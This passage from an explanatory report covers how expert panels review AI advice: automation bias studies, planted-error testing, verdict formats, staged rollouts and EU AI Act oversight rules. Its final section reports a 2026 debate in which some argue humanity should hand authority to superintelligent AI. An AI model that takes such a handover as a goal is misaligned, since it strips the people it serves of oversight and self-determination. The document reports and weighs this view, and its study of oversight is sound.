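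Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. PxDx was also a simple matching rule, far less capable than current AI. But the doctors' formal role was close to a panel's, since they were the legal safeguard against the computer's mistakes.

Cigna sent its doctors a monthly scorecard showing how fast they cleared PxDx cases. It also expected only 5% of patients to appeal, so a low number of appeals would have been weak evidence that the rejections were right. One patient, himself a doctor, appealed over a $350 blood test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the rejection, and an outside reviewer overturned it seven months after the test.

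Patients sued Cigna, and in 2025 a federal judge let part of the case proceed, according to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025). Cigna had argued that its doctors' use of the algorithm met its plans' requirement for a decision by a medical director. The judge found that the plans did not allow an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". The judge ruled only on whether the patients had a plausible claim, and the case remains undecided. The *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) proposes a schedule in which arguments over whether the case can become a class action run until March 2027.

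### Why reviewers stop checking

Automation bias affects even people who have the time, energy and skill to find a mistake. When they see the AI's answer first, or stated with confidence, they give too little weight to the evidence against it, so giving them more time may not help.

Fatigue can make reviewers miss mistakes they would have caught when rested. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, notes that vigilance declines with tiredness, interruptions and heavy caseloads. A panel can check for fatigue by comparing how many mistakes its members catch in the first and last hours of a long session.

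Time pressure affects fresh reviewers too. An expert who gets 20 minutes to review a forecast that takes three hours to check can approve it, reject it without a good reason, or ask for a delay, and approving is usually easiest. When verification pressure is well above 1, even conscientious members will approve some forecasts without properly checking them.

Reviewers can also lose the skill they need. Sánchez reports a study in which doctors performing colonoscopies without AI found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before their clinics began using AI routinely and in 22.4% afterwards. This was a single before-and-after comparison, so other changes may explain the drop. People may absorb an AI's mistakes too. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) describes an earlier experiment by the same researchers, in which people who had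 worked with a biased AI kept repeating its bias after the help stopped. A disease modeller who has spent three years only reading AI forecasts could have both problems.

Finally, approval may be safer for the reviewer. Someone who approves bad advice can share the blame with the AI's supplier and eleven colleagues, while someone who blocks good advice may have to answer for it alone. If a health authority praises fast verdicts and opens an inquiry after every override, members will learn to approve. Training them to think critically won't change that. The authority would have to stop rewarding speed alone and examine a random sample of approvals as closely as it examines overrides.

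### What experts do when the AI is wrong

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch and colleagues, 2023), an early experiment, showed how strong automation bias can be. The researchers asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, and deliberately made some of the suggestions wrong. The least experienced radiologists graded about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, and about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced graded 82% correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 46% when it was wrong, so even they made mistakes on more than half of the images with wrong suggestions.

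*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* reports the fall in resistance to wrong advice mentioned earlier, from 92% to 35%. In this study of skin disease, 46 physicians each answered 16 questions alone, then saw an AI's answer with the passages it cited. They judged whether each passage supported the AI's answer, and could then change their own. In 48 decisions, the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong. Physicians kept their correct answer in 23 of the 25 decisions where no citation seemed to support the AI, but in only 8 of the 23 where at least one did.

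Every answer came with citations, so the comparison is between citations that physicians found convincing and ones they didn't. The researchers did not assign convincing citations at random, and the questions that had them may also have been harder. The groups are small, and the 95% interval around the 35% is about 17% to 53%. Still, the gap is large enough that a panel should finish checking the important sources before most members read the AI's conclusion.

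The largest of these experiments tested whether people treat an AI's mistake differently from a colleague's. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, showed 1,339 Greek teachers a pupil's exercise with a mark of 5 out of 10. A list showed which of the five answers were correct, so teachers could easily work out the fair mark, which was 8 in some cases and 2 in others. The researchers told each teacher, at random, that the 5 came from either a colleague or an AI.

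When the mark was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from a colleague ended up 1.39 points from the fair mark on average. The AI label widened this gap by an estimated 22% in the researchers' regression, though the plain averages differ by about 14%. When the mark was too generous, the label made no clear difference. One of the researchers suggests in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* that teachers may read strictness as competence. If panels do the same, they could scrutinize a severe recommendation, such as a long lockdown, less than a mild one, though nobody seems to have tested this.

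The teachers who deferred most to harsh AI marks were younger, more highly educated and more confident with technology, so an authority that fills its panel with enthusiastic AI users might be choosing the people least likely to object. Teachers corrected the AI's harsh marks less than a colleague's, even though on average they rated the AI less favourably, including on ability and fairness. Asking panel members whether they trust the AI is therefore a poor way to find out whether they defer to it.

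Physicians can also keep believing an AI while evidence against it accumulates. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, gave physicians 60 fictitious patients, whom an AI had labelled as highly or barely sensitive to a new drug. The labels had no bearing on recovery. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and then saw whether the patient recovered. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, with 118 physicians, 70% recovered with or without the drug.

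| | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled barely sensitive | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working drug: patients treated | 89% | 56% | – |
| Working drug: judged effectiveness, 0 to 100 | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 for both |
| Useless drug: patients treated | 78% | 37% | – |
| Useless drug: judged effectiveness, 0 to 100 | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 for both |

The labels changed which patients the physicians treated, and so what they could learn. In the first experiment, the average physician left only about 3 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few to show how such patients do without the drug. The physicians had no medical history to consult and no initial reason to doubt the labels, so doctors with real patients might do better. But a panel could have the same problem. If an AI labels some districts as high-risk and officials act only there, nobody will learn how those districts would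 have done without the measure, or whether the others needed it. Choosing at random whether to act in a few borderline districts would provide a comparison.

### When experts trust the AI too little

Experts also sometimes rely too little on AI. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) varied whether professional radiologists saw an AI's predictions and whether they had the patient's background information. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight relative to their own judgment. They also treated the predictions and their own judgment as independent evidence, although both depended on the same image. As a result, the AI's help did not reliably make them more accurate.

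In a related online fact-checking experiment, *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky again found that people gave AI predictions too little weight, but also that they made less effort when the AI was confident. So a reviewer can distrust an AI and still fail to check its work, for example by rejecting a forecast on instinct. Frequent overrides therefore don't show that a panel is checking the AI's recommendations.

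An override improves accuracy only if, on the overridden cases, the panel is right more often than the AI. The effect is

change in accuracy = v × (P − A)

where v is the share of recommendations that the panel overrides, P is how often the panel is right on those cases, and A is how often the AI is right on them. Suppose an AI is right on 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions and the panel overrides it on 10. If the panel is right on 6 of those 10, the total rises to 92. If it is right on only 3, the total falls to 86. The panel doesn't need to be better than the AI overall, but it does need to recognise the cases in which the AI is likely to be wrong.

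The physicians in the skin-disease study fell short of this standard. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% alone to 82.6% with the AI's help, but the study's counts imply that the AI's own answers were right 87.5% of the time. In 67 of the 736 decisions, the AI was right and the physician's final answer was wrong. The reverse was true in 31, so accepting every AI answer would have given 36 more correct decisions.

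Even so, a panel shouldn't accept every recommendation. The questions were multiple-choice and came from existing medical question sets, and the AI's accuracy on a new virus or an unprecedented drought is unknown. The two kinds of error may also do different amounts of harm. In the earlier intensive-care example, following wrong advice caused 100 deaths and rejecting sound advice caused 50. In that case, overriding the AI saves lives on average if it has more than a one-third chance of being wrong. At exactly one-third, the expected deaths are the same either way (1/3 × 100 = 2/3 × 50).

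When a panel refuses a measure such as a school closure, it is often hard to tell afterwards whether the panel or the AI was right. But both can predict how many people will need a hospital bed if schools stay open, and someone can later compare the predictions with the actual number. Where AI forecasts already beat official ones, as some do in weather, members should have a specific reason to override the AI, such as a broken gauge or a closed road that it didn't know about.

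### What approval rates and time can reveal

A 98% approval rate doesn't show that a panel is rubber-stamping, because 98% of the advice may be sound. If 20 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, a careful panel that rejects exactly those 20 has the same approval rate as a careless one that rejects 20 at random and catches, on average, fewer than one of the wrong ones. A sudden change in the rate is more informative. If it rises from 80% to 98% in the month when the workload doubles, someone should find out whether the advice improved or the panel stopped checking.

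A very short decision time can show that reviewers did not properly check a recommendation. Nobody can read a 40-page forecast and trace its sources in two minutes, or even open a patient's file in 1.2 seconds. A long decision time is much weaker evidence of a proper check, since a document can sit open on a screen unread. If the authority sets a minimum time, members may wait before they click. It is better to log what the reviewers did, including which sources they opened, which calculations they reran and which questions they sent back.

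A panel that records private answers before showing the AI's can learn more. On questions whose true answers later become known, it can calculate two shares:

- of the cases where a member was wrong and the AI was right, how often the member switched to the AI's answer;
- of the cases where a member was right and the AI was wrong, how often the member kept their own.

Ideally, both shares would be close to 100%. Blind deference produces a high first share and a low second one, while stubbornness does the reverse. In the skin-disease study they were 64.3% and 64.6%, so the physicians were neither simply obeying the AI nor ignoring it. But these averages hid how poorly the physicians did when a wrong answer appeared to have a source, so a panel should calculate the second share separately for advice with convincing citations.

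Two people who check the same recommendation separately can also estimate how many mistakes both have missed. If one finds 12 mistakes, the other finds 10, and 6 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20. Together they have found 16, so about 4 remain. The estimate assumes that the reviewers work independently and that every mistake is equally easy to find. Real reviewers tend to notice the same obvious mistakes and miss the same subtle ones, so the true total is probably higher.

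### Planting errors

Planting errors is a more direct way to measure the panel's checking, because someone knows the right answer in advance. A small team outside the panel takes a genuine recommendation, changes one thing, and adds it to the review queue. In the school example, the team might replace this week's number of free hospital beds with last month's, or cite a study that measured something else. Panel members know that some recommendations contain planted errors, but not which ones.

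If the panel catches 14 of 20 planted errors, its measured catch rate is 70%. With so few tests, the 95% interval runs from about 48% to 85%, so the panel might be missing anywhere from one in seven such errors to half of them.

| Planted errors | Caught | Catch rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14 | 70% | 48% to 85% |
| 50 | 35 | 70% | 56% to 81% |
| 200 | 140 | 70% | 63% to 76% |

These intervals assume that each test is independent and equally difficult. Twenty full reviews of planted recommendations would use two weeks of the hypothetical panel's capacity, so most tests should cover single claims that take an hour or less to check. Separate results for data, sources, calculations and missing options would show where the panel is weak, though each figure would then rest on fewer tests.

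The panel also needs test cases with no errors, because a panel that rejected everything would catch every mistake. Like the EduPanel study described earlier, the panel should report both how many errors it catches and how often it objects to correct work.

Reviewers may learn to recognise planted errors if the testers always change a number, write in a slightly different style or reuse the same trick. The panel would then score well on the tests without getting better at finding errors in real advice. The most realistic test material is mistakes that AI systems made and someone caught later. Different people should prepare the tests each time, and members shouldn't be able to search for the original recommendation and compare the two versions.

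A missed planted error could also reach a real decision, for example if an official copies the false number of hospital beds into a briefing before anyone reveals the test. One person outside the panel should therefore keep a sealed list of the planted errors and remove each error before any verdict goes to the deciding body. If the panel uses a map of claims, that person can also check that nobody has carried the false claim into another document. When an emergency leaves only hours to decide, running these tests on old cases is safer than running them in the live queue.

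Airports have long used a similar method. Software called threat image projection inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. After the screener decides, the software reveals the artificial threat and records whether the screener found it. The screener can then look at the real bag again before it moves on. A panel needs the same immediate correction, which would also show its members what they had missed.

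Planted images also change how often screeners see a threat, which can affect how well they search. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Planting errors may therefore help keep reviewers alert when real errors are rare. But if 10% of the items in a test contain planted errors and only 1% of ordinary advice is wrong, the panel may look better in the test than it is at other times. The panel should plant errors at a steady low rate instead of holding one intensive test a year.

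### Which remedies work

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) says that researchers know surprisingly little about what makes people and AI work well together. The evidence on remedies comes mostly from studies of individuals, and none of the remedies below appears to have been tested in a trial with a whole panel reviewing AI policy advice.

Asking experts to judge before they see the AI's opinion is a popular idea, and the German cancer board described earlier worked this way. Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested it in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, giving 70 doctors an hour to work through up to six written cases. Some doctors diagnosed each case before seeing the AI's opinion, and others saw the AI's opinion first.

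| Who made the diagnosis | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors without AI | 75% |
| Doctors who judged first, then saw the AI's opinion | 82% |
| Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Judging first did not produce better diagnoses. The three-point difference between the two orders could be due to chance, and the trial was too small to detect a modest effect. The doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. But the AI was usually right in these cases, so seeing its answers early would tend to help. The trial didn't test what happens when most of the AI's advice is wrong.

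*Who Goes First?* (2022), an earlier experiment with radiologists who read animal X-rays, suggests why the order of human and AI judgments may not matter much on average. Radiologists who recorded a provisional diagnosis were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether it was right or wrong. Committing to an answer seems to make people more independent without making them better at telling good advice from bad.

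A panel still has a good reason to judge before seeing the AI's recommendation, because without the members' own answers nobody can measure how much they defer to the AI. But it should not show those answers to the AI. In a sample of 58 cases, Everett and colleagues found that the AI's list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases when it was given them, compared with 3% when it wasn't. In the workflow that Lopez and colleagues designed, the AI asks doctors whether they want to share their reasoning before it begins. A panel should always decline, so that the AI and the experts form separate opinions that can be compared afterwards.

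Making people pause when they disagree with the AI may help. In *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, Liu and Wu asked 96 physicians to diagnose ten written cases, see the AI's advice and then decide whether to change their answer. Physicians who were told that they bore full responsibility were right 59.6% of the time, compared with 59.2% for a group given no special instructions. A third group, which saw prompts about responsibility when the physician and the AI disagreed, was right 71.7% of the time. A fourth group, which was told that physicians and AI developers shared responsibility equally, was right 49.6% of the time, though that drop could be due to chance.

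Each group had only 24 physicians, so another team should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on the size of the effect. But the method would be easy for a panel to try. Whenever a member's private answer differs from the AI's, the panel could use its form to ask the member to name the evidence that decides between the two answers and to sign the choice. A general statement that "the panel is responsible" probably does little to reduce rubber-stamping.

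Warnings help somewhat. In three experiments with a simulated diagnosis task, Vicente and Matute found that people copied an AI's bias less after a warning about possible errors. Saying that the AI was wrong 20% of the time worked better than the equivalent statement that it was right 80% of the time. But in the third experiment, people who received both the warning and the AI's help still made more mistakes than people who worked alone. This shows that a warning can't make a badly biased system safe, but not that AI help is usually harmful, because the AI in these experiments made systematic errors on an easy task. Training has limits too. Sánchez cites a trial in which bad AI advice misled even physicians trained in how AI works.

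Explanations of AI recommendations do not reliably prevent rubber-stamping. *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which written explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained significant errors. It also cites an experiment in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the harm. Vicente and Matute describe the evidence as mixed and cite a meta-analysis that found explanations had no significant overall effect on how well people and AI perform together.

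Research on human groups gives some support for assigning a member to argue against the recommendation. *Effects of devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry on decision making* (Schwenk, 1990) combined earlier experiments and found that people made better decisions when a critic challenged an expert's advice than when they received the advice alone. However, *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) found that someone who truly disagreed stimulated more original solutions than someone playing the part. A panel should therefore look first for a member who has real doubts and assign a critic only if nobody does. The role should rotate, because the others may learn to ignore a person who always objects.

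Rotation can also limit fatigue. European Union rules normally allow airport screeners to view images for no more than 20 minutes at a stretch. Policy review is slower and more varied, so the same limit wouldn't suit it. But a panel could change who checks the forecasts every few hours and who checks each AI system every few months. A newcomer, however, may not know that a system tends to underestimate hospital admissions in winter. A written record of each system's past mistakes would preserve some of that knowledge.

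A workload cap reduces fatigue and time pressure, but it lengthens the queue or leaves more advice unread. The cap won't remove automation bias. In the Greek experiment, each teacher reviewed only one exercise, with the correct and incorrect answers already marked, and many still left the grade too low.

Regular practice without AI is a sensible way to guard against losing skill, though its effect on panels is unknown. Once a month, each specialist could forecast an outbreak or a river level from the raw data and compare the forecast with what happened. If these unaided forecasts become less accurate over the years, the panel will know it is losing the ability to notice when the AI is wrong. It can then schedule more practice or recruit people who still do such work by hand.

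## Turning the panel's verdict into action

A panel's verdict has to make clear what officials may do and for how long. Suppose hospitals are almost full in the region with the new virus. An AI system recommends sending recovering patients home two days earlier than usual, each with a fingertip meter that measures blood oxygen. The panel finds no serious mistake in the recommendation, but no hospital has tried the plan. Rejecting it would keep the beds full, but approving it without limits would expose thousands of patients to it at once.

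### Five verdicts

| Verdict | When it fits | What officials may do |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | The main claims have passed their checks | Carry out the plan until the approval expires |
| Accept with conditions | The plan is sound only if something else is in place, such as a daily phone call to each patient | Start once a named person confirms that it is |
| Test first | No check on paper can show how patients will fare | Start with a small group |
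| Return with questions | An answer could arrive in time and change the verdict | Wait until a set date, or follow the agreed default |
| Refuse | A main claim is wrong, or the likely harm outweighs the benefit | Keep the current practice or choose another option |

Here the panel would probably choose "test first". Its record could be short.

| Entry | In the example |
|---|---|
| Reasons | In past records, most patients who got worse did so before the proposed day of discharge |
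| Confidence | 80% that fewer than 7.5% of patients will return as emergencies within a week |
| Dissent | One nurse expects patients who live alone to misread the meter |
| Unchecked claims | Whether this brand of meter is accurate on darker skin |
| Expiry | In six weeks, or sooner if a new variant spreads or the supplier replaces the AI model |

People can later check the panel's confidence figures against what happened. If the panel assigns 80% confidence to each of 50 statements, about 40 should turn out true, and a much lower number would show that it is overconfident. When the panel rejects a recommendation, it should say whether it found evidence of harm or too little evidence of benefit, since only the second is a reason to collect more data. When it sends questions back to the AI's operators, it should set a deadline for answers, or the recommendation may lapse without anyone having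 to defend rejecting it.

The law firm DLA Piper advises organisations to record and analyse overrides, and to use patterns of disagreement to improve monitoring, training and the system itself. If the panel keeps rejecting a system's estimates of hospital stays, for instance, someone should correct the estimates before the next recommendation.

### Who has the last word

Most panels of this kind would only advise, so the deciding body could act against their verdict. A government could instead make a panel's refusal binding, so that nobody may carry out a rejected plan unless the panel changes its mind.

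| | The panel advises | The panel's refusal binds |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | The deciding body can act before the panel finishes | Everyone waits, unless the law sets a deadline |
| Accountability | The deciding body answers for the choice | The panel answers for blocking a plan, but voters can't remove its members |
| Temptation | Ministers ignore unwelcome verdicts and present welcome ones as the experts' decision | Ministers leave unpopular choices to the panel, whose members may refuse too often to protect themselves |

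England's 2020 exam grades show that advisers can have little influence. According to the EDPS, the regulator set up an advisory group with no power over the algorithm, and responded to the Royal Statistical Society's offer of help with non-disclosure agreements and limited engagement.

Formal power to decide isn't enough either. From 2017, police in Durham, England, used an algorithm called HART to rate suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decision on custody or rehabilitation, but they frequently followed the algorithm. The EDPS suggests that where people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation using it should presume the decisions are automated and build its safeguards accordingly. It also notes that people may avoid overriding a system for fear of the consequences if it later proves right. A panel with the power to refuse recommendations therefore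 needs protection from punishment for refusals that were reasonable at the time.

The weight a verdict deserves depends on the panel's error rates, which planted errors help to measure. In the earlier intensive-care example, 20% of the advice was wrong, and the panel caught 60% of the wrong advice and rejected 10% of the sound advice. Out of 100 recommendations, it would approve 80, of which 8 would be wrong, and refuse 20, of which 8 would be sound. An approved recommendation would therefore have a 10% chance of being wrong, down from 20% before review. But 40% of the refusals would be mistakes, which is a strong reason not to make every refusal final.

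A sensible compromise is to let the panel advise in most cases and make its refusal binding only for high-stakes, irreversible actions, such as culling all the poultry in a region. A binding refusal should rest on a fault in the facts or the forecast, because the panel has no special authority over value judgments. A second group of experts could hear an appeal within two days.

When the panel only advises, the minister should publish the reasons for following or departing from its verdict. Saying that the experts approved a plan or that the AI recommended it doesn't explain why fuller hospitals are worse than sending some patients home too soon. The EDPS warns against using human involvement to deflect accountability for a system's decisions. The supplier should answer for how the system works, the panel for the quality of its checks, and the minister for the choice.

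### A staged rollout, step by step

A staged rollout applies a measure to a small group first and widens it only if set conditions are met. The early discharges could be staged as follows.

1. Two hospitals list the patients who qualify and draw lots. Two hundred go home early and 200 on the usual day. If doctors chose, they would probably send the healthiest patients home early, which would make the plan look safer than it is.

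2. Before the first patient leaves, the panel fixes what to count: emergency returns within seven days, deaths, infections among people in the same household, and days of bed use saved. Staff who don't run the scheme do the counting.

3. The panel sets a stopping threshold. Normally about 5% of such patients return as emergencies within a week, or 10 in 200. The rollout stops if 16 of the early group return.

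4. The deciding body names a senior doctor, and a deputy, who can stop the rollout the same day without asking the minister, the panel or the AI's supplier. Only a new verdict can restart it.

5. The plan widens to 1,000 patients in ten hospitals if all 200 have been home for a week, fewer than 16 have returned, reviewers have traced no death to the early discharge, and the scheme has saved at least 300 of the expected 400 bed-days. A plan that does no harm but frees no beds isn't worth widening.

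Any threshold will sometimes stop a harmless plan or let a harmful one continue. The table gives the chance that the rollout stops, assuming patients' outcomes are independent.

| Stop when this many of 200 return | If the true rate is still 5% | If it has risen to 7.5% | If it has doubled to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 20% | 74% | 97% |
| 16 | 4% | 43% | 86% |
| 20 | 0.3% | 11% | 53% |

With a threshold of 16, the hospitals would usually notice if the plan doubled emergency returns, but they would miss a rise to 7.5% more often than not. The next stage is better at detecting smaller harms. If the hospitals stop when 64 of the 1,000 patients return, they have about a 3% chance of stopping a harmless plan and a 92% chance of stopping one that raises the return rate to 7.5%.

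These figures assume the usual 5% still holds. The patients who went home on the normal day show whether it does. If 15 of them also return, the virus may have become more severe, and early discharge may not be to blame.

Testing also takes time. If the two hospitals need ten days to send 200 patients home early, and follow-up takes another week, the first stage lasts 17 days. An outbreak that doubles every five days grows about tenfold in that time. Twenty hospitals working at the same rate could enrol the 200 patients in a single day and finish in eight, while the outbreak grew threefold. In a fast epidemic, spreading a small test over many places may be better than running it in one or two.

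Some harms would go undetected during this rollout. Suppose early discharge causes one extra death in every 2,000 patients. The first stage has only about a 10% chance of including even one such death, and doctors might attribute it to the virus. If the region later sent 40,000 patients home early, about 20 would die as a result. Lasting lung damage might take six months to appear, long after every hospital had adopted the plan.

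Other problems come from the scheme's size. Two hospitals can probably find nurses to phone 200 patients every day, but a region may not have enough nurses to phone 5,000. The hospitals should therefore keep counting after each expansion, and the panel should review the plan again when the six-month results arrive.

### When the panel has not finished

The deciding body should choose beforehand what happens if time runs out. In the intensive-care example, acting without a review would lead to 20 deaths on average (a 20% chance of 100 deaths) and doing nothing would lead to 40 (an 80% chance of 50 deaths), so the default should be to act. If the AI recommends slaughtering a region's breeding cattle, which would take years to replace, the default should be to wait or take a smaller step, such as banning the movement of animals.

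If unreviewed advice takes effect by default, an office that wants its plan approved has a reason to send it late or leave out data that would take time to check. The review period should start only when the panel has everything it needs. Someone should also publish how many recommendations took effect without a verdict, to show how much the panel is reviewing.

A provisional approval is safer than an automatic yes. The chair and two specialists could check the most important claims in a few hours and approve the plan for 72 hours. The approval ends unless the full panel votes to extend it, so nobody has to campaign to end a temporary measure. One extension is probably enough before a full review, since a plan that is renewed repeatedly can become permanent by habit. The approval must also include steps for stopping the plan safely. When the early-discharge plan expires, for example, hospitals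 stop sending new patients home early, but those already at home keep their meters and daily calls.

Before a crisis begins, the panel can spend weeks examining a plan that specifies what triggers a measure, what the measure involves and when it ends. For example, hospitals could postpone non-urgent operations for one week if fewer than 5% of hospital beds are free on two consecutive days. During the crisis, a few members need only confirm that the bed counts are right and that the situation resembles the one in the plan. The second check needs careful thought, because a plan written for influenza may work poorly for a virus that mainly affects children.

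### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the company that supplies a system must make it possible for the people who oversee it to:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- stay aware of automation bias, particularly when the system makes recommendations for people to decide on;
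- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse that output, or decide not to use the system;
- stop the system safely.

When a system identifies people remotely from features such as their faces, Article 14 requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for uses such as policing and border control. It doesn't require a second reviewer for other systems.

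None of these duties applies yet, because in July the EU postponed their start date of 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and national supervision, which made compliance harder than expected. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in listed areas such as education and essential services, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a law firm's summary.

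Even then, Article 14 probably won't cover most advice to governments on epidemics, climate, food or water. Two of the listed areas come close. One, described in the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, includes AI that serves as a safety component in running a water supply. But under the July regulation, a system meant only to optimise performance or make a service more efficient has no safety function. Draft guidelines that the Commission published in May also exclude infrastructure systems that merely inform, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, another law firm's analysis, calls the result a "narrow gateway". An AI system that shuts a valve when it detects contaminated water might qualify, but one that advises a ministry on rationing a reservoir probably would not.

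The other area is public benefits, where the European Commission's *Essential Services* covers AI that helps decide whether a particular person qualifies for essential public assistance. This could include choosing which families receive food aid in a shortage, but not advising a government on how much grain to store. Within the listed areas, a supplier can't easily escape the rules by saying that its system only advises. Cuatrecasas reads the draft guidelines to mean that the exemption for preparatory work doesn't cover a system that produces a specific recommendation.

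Lawyers have also criticised the clause on automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that it requires suppliers only to make awareness of the bias possible, although the bias also stems from a system's design and the setting where people use it. The bias arises in the organisation that uses the system and chooses the overseers. A separate article requires that organisation to pick competent people, but the clause on automation bias applies only to the supplier.

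The clause would also be difficult to enforce. To prove that automation bias affected a decision, a court may need to know what an unbiased person would have decided, and often nobody can establish that. Laux and Ruschemeier want the technical standards that accompany the Act to refer to current research on how people work with AI, and want both suppliers and users to be accountable. The experiments on warnings described earlier support their criticism, since people who knew about the AI's errors still copied some of them.

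A government can write the duties of Article 14 into its contract with the supplier now, without waiting for 2027 or for a court to settle which systems the article covers. It can also require its own officials to measure how often reviewers miss planted errors.

### Should people always decide?

All these arrangements leave the final choice to people. In November 2026, leaders of the largest AI companies argued publicly about whether people should keep that role once AI far surpasses them. During this argument, Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some employees of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, believe humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should. Mills cited unnamed people familiar with the company's internal discussions. Anthropic replied that it trains Claude not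 to undermine human oversight and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has often argued for human control.

Supporters of delegating decisions to AI say that if it can demonstrably prevent disasters better than any person, refusing to let it decide becomes irrational or even unethical. They compare this to self-driving cars, arguing that people should drive much less once statistics show that the cars are safer than human drivers. Some of the evidence on expert review supports this view. The physicians in the skin-disease study would have done better by accepting every answer from the AI, and a slow review can lead to more deaths than it prevents.

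The main argument for keeping human authority is about consent, and it would hold even if the AI made better decisions. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, asks what democracy would mean if people no longer chose their society's direction, and when most of humanity would have agreed to this. Teslo also doubts that anyone could verify that an AI was benevolent enough to trust with that power. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". His colleague Dean Ball thinks many people in the industry expect AI to take charge because it seems inevitable rather than good, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026).

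Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wants people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) describes how he distinguished between AI governing society, which he opposes, and AI completing a particular task from start to finish, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports him saying that the second kind of use is clearly desirable in many cases and would save many lives. But he said society should not give up legitimacy or self-determination to gain efficiency or security. He also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without building anything different.

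People disagree about whether this was Amodei's position all along. In February he said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI, though he has also said that people should stay in charge of many decisions even if they decide worse than AI would. The Straits Times noted in *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) that his reply did not address the earlier remarks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds the reply consistent with Amodei's public statements and argues that critics of a handover have no workable alternative except not building superintelligent AI. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports a handover.

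Panels can usefully distinguish governing from completing a task, but many recommendations involve both. Predicting a river's height tomorrow is a task, while choosing to flood farmland to keep a town dry is governing, because somebody has to justify the loss to the farmers. If one AI system forecasts the flood, ranks the options and estimates that only an hour remains, the minister may still sign the order but has little left to decide.

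The comparison with self-driving cars also has limits. Cars make millions of similar trips, so statisticians can compare their crashes with those of human drivers. New pandemics are rare and differ from each other, and nobody can observe what would have happened under another policy. People could come to trust an AI system much sooner in work it repeats often, such as timing the opening of a flood gate. A government could delegate that timing if it first set the permitted water levels, had engineers compare the results with past practice, and kept an operator who could take back control. It could still require an elected council to decide in advance which fields may flood.

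## Disease control: reviewing vaccine choices and outbreak measures

Flu vaccine selection is a good test of expert review because a panel chooses strains twice a year and later learns which viruses spread. Flu viruses mutate constantly, so a vaccine may not match the ones that circulate. Between 2012 and 2021, vaccination cut Americans' risk of an outpatient visit for flu by less than 40% on average, according to *Influenza vaccine strain selection with an AI-based evolutionary and antigenicity model* (2025). Several AI systems can now also propose strains, so the experts can compare their choice with an AI system's.

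### How WHO's advisers choose the strains

WHO convenes a group of advisers every February to recommend vaccine strains for the northern hemisphere's next flu season, and every September for the southern hemisphere's. For the September 2026 meeting, WHO (2026) invited people from its flu reference laboratories, national influenza centres, laboratories that support vaccine regulation, a modelling centre and a network of experts on flu in animals. They compare the genes of circulating viruses and study laboratory tests of how well antibodies recognise each one. They also review blood tests from vaccine studies and countries' reports of illness, and decide whether new candidate vaccines are needed against bird flu or other animal viruses in case of a pandemic.

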